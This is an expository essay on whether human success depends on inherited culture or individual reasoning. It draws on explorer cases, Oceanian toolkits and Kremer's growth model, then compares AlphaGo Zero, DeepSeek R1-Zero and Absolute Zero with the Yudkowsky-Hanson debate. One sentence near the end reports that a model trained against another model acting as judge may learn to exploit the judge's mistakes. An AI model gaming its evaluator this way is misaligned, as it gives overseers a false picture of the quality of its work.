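The people in these experiments had minutes or hours to learn a small task. The historical record contains longer and harsher tests, in which capable adults had to live off unfamiliar land without local people's knowledge. Strain's party in Panama is one example, but anthropologists of culture more often cite two others, in the Canadian Arctic and the Australian desert.

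### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships to look for a sea route around the north of Canada. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call the expedition the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, food ran short, and the crew tried to walk out. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit families had raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

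Getting that fat took a lot of knowledge. In winter the Inuit hunted seals at the breathing holes seals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, then felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler so he could plan his thrust. He covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark in five layers of footwear, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. To hunt caribou he needed a powerful bow, but he had only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from, so he made it short and lashed a web of sinew to its back to stop it breaking.

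The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the local Inuit, the Netsilik, who showed him how to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. With these skills his party survived both winters, and it later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills set out to cross Australia from south to north. Henrich and McElreath recount the expedition in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. Burke, Wills and two companions left their base camp at Cooper's Creek with camels and twelve weeks of food. One man died on the return journey, and the other three reached the camp soon after their support party had left. They couldn't work out how to catch the fish in the creek or trap birds and rats. They lived on gifts of fish from Aboriginal people and on bread made from nardoo, a fern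 the local people also ate.

Nardoo is poisonous unless properly prepared. According to Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the explorers Burke, Wills and John King ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast it first. Burke and Wills ate what seemed to be enough but grew weaker until they died. King lived with the Yandruwandha people for months until a search party found him.

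*Book Review* (2019), an online essay on a book by Henrich, draws the usual conclusion that no clever Inuit or Fuegian simply reasoned out how to live in their environment. If one had, "smart European explorers should have been able to reason it out too."

### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Boyd and his coauthors use these cases against Pinker, who attributes human success mostly to reasoning. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker starts from the fact that nearly all food except fruit is part of another organism, which has defences. Plants are poisonous, and animals run or hide. These defences improve only at the pace of natural selection, but a person who thinks about cause and effect can devise a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within a lifetime. Pinker calls this way of life the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

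One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else, smoke it out with material from old termite nests, and seal the other exits where smoke rises. One group dug several holes and missed the animal each time. A hunter then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

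Pinker says that some of this was inherited and some improvised on the spot. He thinks language makes knowledge far more valuable, because people can teach others to fish without forgetting how to fish themselves. So he accepts that people learn from earlier generations, but he rejects a primary role for cultural evolution, beyond "what we call 'history'".

Boyd and colleagues reply that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to live in even one such habitat. In their account of the "cultural niche", people copy those who seem successful and occasionally make small changes, and good designs build up without anyone fully understanding them. They add that Pinker's explanation, that copying evolved because it spares people the effort of discovery, faces Rogers's paradox.

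The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about understanding. If reasoning produced a technique, and people passed on the reasons with it, its users should know why it works, but often they don't. Fijian women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the same taboos. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Small amounts of the cyanide have no taste but do serious harm over the years, so a cook who relied on her own senses would conclude that she could safely skip some of the processing.

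In these examples the harm is slow or invisible, which is where individual reasoning is at its worst. A hunter whose harpoon fails finds out immediately. The history of the kayak keel in Greenland, which Boyd and colleagues themselves recount, is probably more typical of tools. Hunters there could not fire a gun from a kayak because it veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but they made it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where they worked. Over the next 50 years other hunters refined the plate into the modern keel. Reimer's reasoning started the process, but the design succeeded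 only through copying and a lucky accident.

Pinker proposes a genetic test. If he is right, many genes that affect intelligence, language and social life should show signs of natural selection in the human lineage. But Boyd and his coauthors also expect selection to have shaped the mind, in their case mainly for learning from others, so the test would hardly distinguish the two accounts. Such signs could count against a theory that attributes everything to culture, which they do not hold.

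### What the explorers can't show

The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people around them, so brains can't explain who lived and who died. The cases therefore separate culture from intelligence quite well, and they are good evidence that people in such places need inherited knowledge to survive.

Cases like the Franklin expedition are much weaker evidence about where a society's stock of knowledge came from than about how much people depend on it. The Netsilik had built up their knowledge over many generations, during which their ancestors presumably reasoned as well as copied. Franklin's men had two years at most, and they had little reason to practise seal hunting while their food lasted. We can't tell from their failure to reproduce centuries of progress in two years how much of that progress came from thinking. *Book Review* admits that Henrich does little to demystify the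 phrase "cultural evolution".

Amundsen also had only six companions to feed, whereas 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships. The Inuit of the region lived in small groups, and a hundred people in one place might have gone hungry whatever they knew. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* attributes Burke and Wills's running out of food to poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. Franklin's men and Burke and Wills's party were also already weak when they had to start learning.

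The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test because they were at home and under no time pressure. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and most knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found them without kayaks, bows, or the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they adopted the tools immediately. Their population, which had been falling, then grew.

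These people knew that kayaks could be built and badly needed them, but went without for about 40 years. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people can invent whatever their environment requires. However, the epidemic had also left fewer people who might have reinvented the kayak, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effect of a smaller population.

### Population and tools

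Tasmania, which the sea cut off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, is the most famous supposed case of such a loss, and the one Henrich designed his equation to explain. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that there was any such decline. Bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and this happened about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island was cut off. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which must have been harder to learn.

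This is a serious problem for Henrich, because in his model a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first. The Tasmanians may have lost other tools, made of wood or skin, that left no trace, but nobody can count those as evidence. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little depends on a single example, and they leave Tasmania for a separate paper.

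Comparing many societies is a better approach. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the gear that ten Pacific island societies used to fish and gather seafood around the time Europeans arrived. These islands suit the comparison because the sea limited how many outsiders people could learn from, and the societies all faced a broadly similar task.

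| Society | People | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool | Contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | 3.2 | low |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | 4.7 | low |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | 24 | 4.0 | low |
| Yap | 4,791 | 43 | 5.0 | high |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | 33 | 5.0 | high |
| Trobriands | 8,000 | 19 | 4.0 | high |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | 40 | 3.8 | high |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | 6.6 | low |
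| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | 5.4 | high |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | 6.6 | low |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, or roughly 24% more for each doubling of the population. Without Hawaii, the logarithms of population and number of tools still have a correlation of about 0.72 across the other nine societies. Contact between societies may help too, since Yap and Chuuk had more kinds of tool than the larger but more isolated Manus. However, the well-connected Trobriands had fewer than the much smaller Tikopia. It is hard to conclude more from only ten societies.

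Other studies have often failed to find the effect. Vaesen and colleagues count eight that tested population against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk that food will run out. Only two supported population: Kline and Boyd's, and one of farmers and herders on several continents. In four of the other six, only environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were. The proposed explanation is that people make more specialised tools when failing to get food would be dangerous. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, risk predicts the toolkits of North American hunter-gatherers, while population predicts those of food producers.

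Henrich and his coauthors object that these studies used the wrong population. Their theory concerns the number of people who share information, and a census of one hunter-gatherer group doesn't measure that if the group regularly meets its neighbours. The objection is fair, and it explains why islands would show the effect more clearly than continents. But unless someone measures contact independently, defenders of the theory can also use it to explain away any negative result.

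Vaesen and colleagues also point out that neither of the two positive studies controlled for specialization. Larger societies usually have more specialists, and a person who builds canoes full-time will get better at it. Tools could therefore become more complex in large societies because individuals practise more, without any change in how much a population loses through bad copying.

Even if the Oceanian result holds up, it doesn't separate the effect of culture from the effect of having more brains. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* points out that a bigger population could have more tools because it has more inventors or because it forgets less. The first effect comes from individual minds and the second from social learning, and a count of fishing gear combines them. The result does weigh against explaining the differences in tools by innate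 intelligence, since there is no reason to think Hawaiians were born cleverer than Malekulans.

### Dating the start of accumulation

Brain quality matters more over millions of years, because brains changed in that time. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity...* (2024), the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to determine when human ancestors began to depend on cumulative culture. They counted the distinct steps toolmakers took to make stone tools at sites from the earliest known to recent ones. For comparison, they estimated how many steps a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge, from the tools of other primates and from experiments in which inexperienced people or random blows broke stone. The comparison cases took one to six steps.

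Until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used two to four steps to make a tool. Over the next 1.2 million years they used up to about seven, hardly more than in the comparison cases. After about 600,000 years ago the sequences became much longer, with up to 18 steps. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest.

By that time brains had grown a great deal. Human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago and roughly 1,000 to 1,250 by 600,000 years ago, compared with about 1,350 today. Well over half of the growth therefore came before the first clear sign of cumulative culture in stone. This is hard to reconcile with Henrich's view that accumulation began well over a million years ago and drove the brain's expansion over the past two million. It fits better with the more cautious suggestion in *The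 cultural niche* that culture may explain the rapid growth of the last 500,000 years. It also fits the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, in which individual learning can drive brain growth at first and culture can drive it later.

But a date based on stone tools is only a latest possible date. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Hominin cognition*, examined the possessions of three living groups of African foragers and found that they would leave little evidence of complex technology or symbolic behaviour, even though these people's minds are as modern as anyone's. If archaeologists could miss so much about them, they could easily miss a tradition of nets, carrying bags or food preparation from a million years ago.

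Stone tools also did not always become more complex once people had cumulative culture. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a study of 11,667 artefacts from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The median number of blows needed to make one stayed the same for about 95,000 years.

The cause of the long sequences is also unclear. Paige and Perreault take an 18-step method as a sign of culture because one person is unlikely to discover it alone. But the toolmaker also has to keep 18 steps in order, and Morgan and Feldman think that the ability to handle long, nested sequences makes human culture open-ended. If that ability improved around 600,000 years ago, better brains made longer sequences possible and culture supplied the steps. The stone record would look the same if brains had been capable of such sequences long before and only the copying improved.

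A third possibility is that social life changed. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose that accurate copying, teaching and innovation evolved as adaptations to forager life, in which people often move between camps and cooperate with many non-relatives. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, lists the cultural niche among several explanations of human evolution, including a better diet and a long decline in the size of prey. None of these excludes the others.

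### More people, more ideas

Brains did not grow during the last 12,000 years, and economists who study that period usually treat them as constant. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas feed more people. It has four steps:

1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, P, on a fixed amount of land: Y = A·Pᵅ, with α below 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before.
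2. Population grows whenever people have more than they need to subsist, and shrinks when they have less. Output per person therefore stays at subsistence, and better technology results in more people instead of richer ones.
3. Each person has the same chance of coming up with an idea, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population: ΔA/A = g·P, where g measures how inventive each person is.
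4. Putting these together, population grows at the rate g·P/(1 − α), so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

This prediction of smooth acceleration competes with Hanson's account of separate growth modes. Kremer compared the prediction with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, and it fits well for most of that period. On average, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The relation broke down in the late twentieth century, when people became richer and began to have fewer children. The early population figures are as poor as those Hanson used, and a correlation over time can't show that larger populations produced more ideas, since new ideas could instead have allowed populations to grow.

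Kremer therefore added a second test. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and divided the world into regions that had almost no contact until about 1500. The regions began with similar technology, so if more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster and become more densely populated. Around 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36, and Australia 0.026. The regions' levels of technology followed the same order. On Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

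The ranking is striking, but it rests on five cases and was common knowledge before Kremer built his model. Estimates of Tasmania's population density range from 0.018 to 0.074 people per square kilometre, so it may have been either more crowded than Australia or less. Landmasses also differ in more than size. The writer Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia had far more wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate, and that crops spread easily along its east–west axis. A larger landmass would tend to have both more people and more useful species, so the test can't separate their effects.

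If Kremer is right, the regions diverged without any difference in brain quality. But the result depends on culture as much as on population size. A large population whose members all start from scratch makes no more progress than a small one, as in Yudkowsky's example of a hundred million individuals who share nothing. Kremer assumes that ideas spread to everyone in a region and that nobody forgets them, the two things Henrich tries to explain with his equation.

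Step 3 also implies ΔA = g·P·A, so progress (ΔA) is the product of how inventive people are (g), how many of them there are (P), and how much they have inherited (A). Because these factors multiply, this is another model in which credit for progress can't be divided between brains and culture.

### Harder ideas and simultaneous inventions

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contradicts the formula's assumption that a bigger stock of knowledge always makes the next discovery proportionally bigger. The paper treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In the United States, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while the growth rate they produced roughly halved, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Computer chips are a cleaner example because the goal stayed the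 same. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

There are at least two explanations. The easiest discoveries may come first, leaving ones that are harder for anyone to make. Or accumulated knowledge may itself be a burden, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones has found that inventors make their first invention later in life, specialise more, and work in teams more often than they used to. Mesoudi's model, in which people spend more and more of their lives catching up, predicts the same thing.

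The distinction matters for the dependency view because a shortage of easy discoveries would slow down any mind, whereas the burden of learning is so heavy because people learn slowly and die. The figures on research productivity don't show how much of the decline comes from each, but they do show that more people and more inherited knowledge need not produce faster progress. The simple product in Kremer's model is therefore at best a good approximation for earlier periods.

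In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention, and asked whether inventions are inevitable once the culture is ready for them. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite simultaneous invention as evidence for the collective brain, but it seems to bear more directly on the role of individual brains, because if several people independently arrive at the same idea, none of them was indispensable.

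In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared multiple discoveries to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, a ratio of three to one. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three, a ratio of three and a half to one. Chance alone could produce this pattern, though the match is rough and such lists are incomplete, partly because scientists stop working on a problem once someone publishes the answer.

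If Price's model is roughly right, it also undermines the idea that ripe inventions are inevitable. When 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples remain untouched. With 2,000 people, about 135 do. Inherited knowledge determines which discoveries are possible, but how many of those are made depends on how many people are searching.

Inventors differ in ability, whereas the people in this picture are all equally good at reaching. Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus independently, so mathematics did not depend on either man, but it may still have needed people of their ability.

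## AI trained with and without human knowledge

Newton and Leibniz both inherited two thousand years of mathematics, and nobody can find out what either would have achieved without it. But a programmer can leave human knowledge out of an AI system's training and see how far the system gets. The best-known attempt involved Go, a board game people have studied for thousands of years.

### Learning Go from the rules

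In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It had learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind trained its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the new program started with the rules, so it could work out the position after any series of moves and score a finished game. Its design also used the board's grid shape and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. It had no openings, tactics or proverbs, and its first games were random.

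The program contains a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves are worth exploring. This produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than the network's first guess.
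2. The program chooses a move using π and carries on until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The program adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
4. At regular intervals the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

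The network gradually learns to find in a single pass the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations, so the next round of simulations starts from better guesses. The program also adds random noise to its choices to keep its attempts varied. Henrich's equation allows for a lone agent that can do the work of a whole population, and this program comes close to being one.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. But it also had a better network, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of removing human knowledge. When Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design separately, each added about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

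Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human players. It played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, even though the network remained better at predicting human moves. However, that network only imitated people and was not trained through self-play. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and included features designed by hand. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Human knowledge gave these programs a head start but no lasting benefit, and it may have held them back.

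The self-taught AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professional Go players use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It mastered "ladders", long chases that can run across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." This is true of knowledge about how to play Go, but the program's builders relied on decades of work in computer science, including a network design from image recognition and a search method that other researchers had invented for Go programs. The program also needed experience. Silver and colleagues attribute human knowledge of Go to millions of games played over thousands of years, and AlphaGo Zero played millions of its own in three days.

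### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the result

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he argues that accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent any one AI project from racing ahead. He points out that a single laboratory had thrown away centuries of it and got a better player. His summary was "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He also stressed that within two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without redesigning themselves.

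Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for this. Programmers have long had simple tools that outperform people at one task, such as sorting a list, and AlphaGo Zero, he said, was another. He doubted that a few such tools would combine into a system that could do most of the jobs in an economy, which he thought would need an enormous amount of detail. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI systems steadily became more capable without becoming any more complex, and Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence to look for.

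The method soon worked for more than one game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a version called AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within 24 hours in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), again starting from only the rules. But as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, so the knowledge it gains from one game does not carry over to the other. This supports Hanson's description of a narrow tool, although the method can produce a new narrow tool for another game in a day.

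### Why Go was a favourable case

Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. The rules of these games are exact, so a computer can simulate play perfectly with very little computation. Every game also has a clear winner, even when both players move at random, so a program can start learning from the first game.

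Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that an untrained program playing a grandmaster would lose every game and never learn which of its moves were good. When it plays a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and its opponent improves along with it.

Most of what culture transmits lacks these advantages. Nobody can work out from a rulebook how to make bitter manioc safe to eat, and a faster thinker would still have to wait to see whether its cyanide caused harm. In areas like this, inherited knowledge is partly a record of slow, dangerous or expensive experiments.

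Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that Go may be a closed system, but people still took centuries to learn to play it despite having every fact they needed. He added that if Hanson's side now wanted to claim that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would be slow to learn, it should state that as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. That is reasonable, but AlphaGo Zero can't serve as that evidence, because everything it needed to know followed from the rules of Go.

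An AI may also run out of things to learn from self-play. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that in two-player games of this kind, the range of strategies worth playing shrinks as players get better, so their games become less novel. They argue that learning can stay open-ended only in richer settings, where other agents keep changing the problem.

### Starting from human text

Language models, by contrast, start from human knowledge. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To predict well, the network has to pick up grammar, facts, and the ways people argue, calculate and write programs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe human cultural evolution as the process that generated the data these models learn from.

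The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, over 30 times as much text as GPT-3 learned from. The text that models inherit now includes some written by other models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

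To learn something that nobody has written down, a model needs a source of information other than a fixed body of text, however large. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. A program trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result, and neither could people, who had to do the experiment.

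In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something in its environment scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. AlphaGo Zero learned this way from the start, whereas developers usually add reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining.

### Without worked solutions

Before 2025, developers often taught models to reason by training them on solutions that people had written out step by step. DeepSeek skipped this stage with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, but did not show it how to solve them.

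For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. The computer gave each one a reward, r, for being correct and for following the required format. The training method then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. It ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total.

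The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew longer, and it more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it to do so at this stage.

These habits drew on human text, though. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many examples of reasoning. In DeepSeek's account, this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the good ones. An automatic checker selected correct answers from the variety that human text had made possible. A network with random weights would write gibberish, and since practically none of its answers would be correct, it would have almost nothing to learn from.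 In Go, by contrast, a network that plays random moves against itself still wins half its games, so it has wins to learn from.

DeepSeek also found that human-style examples can do harm. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-argument. To fix this, the researchers trained a new version on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning. Its AIME score was only 59.0%, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further training, the finished model, R1, reached 79.8%, but it scored 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The examples and later training did make R1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering everyday requests.

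### Without human questions

R1-Zero still needed people to supply questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that need. Its model sets itself problems about short computer programs. It predicts what a program will produce from a given input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. The computer then runs the program to check the answer.

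The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. It tries each problem several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero, because there is nothing to learn. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves one time in five earns 0.8. Its only starting example was a trivial program that returns its input.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to several pretrained models and tested them on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table shows the average of the two scores.

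| Pretrained model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best similar model trained on human questions. Although it trained only on code, its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 points for models trained on coding questions chosen by people.

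In these tests, the model could improve without a set of human questions, but it still needed pretraining. The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to the stage after pretraining. The size of the gain depended heavily on which pretrained model was used. Llama gained less than a third as much as the Qwen model of similar size. The experiment doesn't show why, but one obvious possibility is that the two had learned different things from text.

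### Library or learner

In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see a model as an intelligent agent in its own right.

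David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the opposite forecast the same year in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own experience, by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results. They think imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and that the gains from human data are slowing.

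R1-Zero fits the first view before its reinforcement learning and the second view afterwards. By 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A library cannot do that, so comparing language models to libraries is now too narrow, at least for mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a new proof may still recombine published ideas. But human proofs often do that too, so this reply would make it hard to distinguish a cultural technology from a thinker.

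Silver and Sutton's forecast has come partly true. Learning from experience is now an important part of training, but the leading models still start with human text. Learning from experience has also worked best where a computer can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that tasks like writing are harder because developers have to use another model as the judge, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of writing better. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that a model trained carelessly on its own output tends to lose its rarer knowledge. To replace inherited knowledge with its own experience, an agent needs a reliable source of correction like those available in Go and mathematics, which is missing in much of life.

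### How the predictions from the debate fared

The online essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, reviewed the debate and assessed whose predictions had held up better.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
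| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Will it be easy to transfer knowledge between AI systems? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will AI need the content that people have accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

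Readers disputed some of these verdicts, objecting that developers were already making small models that matched older ones ten times their size, which suggests that algorithms matter a great deal. That objection has become stronger, since developers have kept finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. But the best systems have also used far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. He once guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as clever as a human's.

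Readers also disagreed about the transfer of knowledge. One pointed out that a language model can train on another's output, but that there seemed to be no way to transfer knowledge directly between two models. Training on output has worked well, though. DeepSeek used R1's written solutions to train several smaller models, which became much better at reasoning. This supports Pope's point that AI developers need not waste what their systems learn. It also complicates Griffiths's expectation that machines might not need teaching. Identical models can copy each other's weights, but a model with a different design learns from R1's worked answers, much as a student would.

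The question about human content matters most for the role of culture. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, supports Yudkowsky's view, but language models support Hanson's, because the most general AI systems built so far are also the ones trained on the most human writing. According to the essay, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far messier play than Go, also needed human games to get started. One reader sided with Hanson on this point because the leading systems relied heavily on imitating people and mostly didn't create new knowledge. Training still begins with heavy imitation, but the claim about new knowledge no longer holds.

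Hanson was right that broad ability would depend on a vast amount of content, but he expected many teams to build up that content and to need one another for it. Instead, a fairly simple network could absorb much of it from text already on the internet. This is nearer to what Yudkowsky says he expected, although the essay reports that a search of the debate found no clear prediction of this. These systems needed human knowledge, but getting it did not hold them back for long, because any well-funded laboratory could collect it.

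### Generations of artificial learners

AlphaGo Zero learned from itself and R1 began by learning from people. A third possibility is for machines to learn from earlier machines, generation after generation. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether this works better than giving one machine the same amount of time. They used three tasks:

- **Memory Sequence.** The agent has to learn a random string of digits by guessing the next one, and gains or loses a point each time.
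- **Goal Sequence.** The agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid and has to visit goals in an order it doesn't know. It can see only the nine squares in front of it.
- **Travelling Salesperson.** The agent looks for the shortest route through a set of cities, some or all of whose positions are hidden.

In one version of the experiment, every generation of agents started with random weights. At first, the new agents could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but the chance of seeing it fell steadily to zero, so by the end they had to do the task alone. They got no reward for imitation, only for doing the task well.

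The generations outperformed the single agent on all three tasks. In Memory Sequence, agents did better after one round of learning from predecessors than a single agent with five generations' worth of training. In Goal Sequence, the generations outperformed a single agent with four rounds' worth of training. In Travelling Salesperson, two generations were enough to overtake a single agent with five generations' worth of training, though later generations improved little.

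Cook and colleagues also tried a version in which the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only by updating their short-term memory. Learning across generations again gave better results, but the agents first had to learn how to learn from others, by watching a helper that knew the answers and sometimes made mistakes. In Memory Sequence, agents trained with a helper that was too accurate came to depend on it and explored too little, so later generations did worse. When the helper made too many mistakes, the agents never learned to use what others did. Too much copying caused a similar problem among Rogers's snerdwumps.

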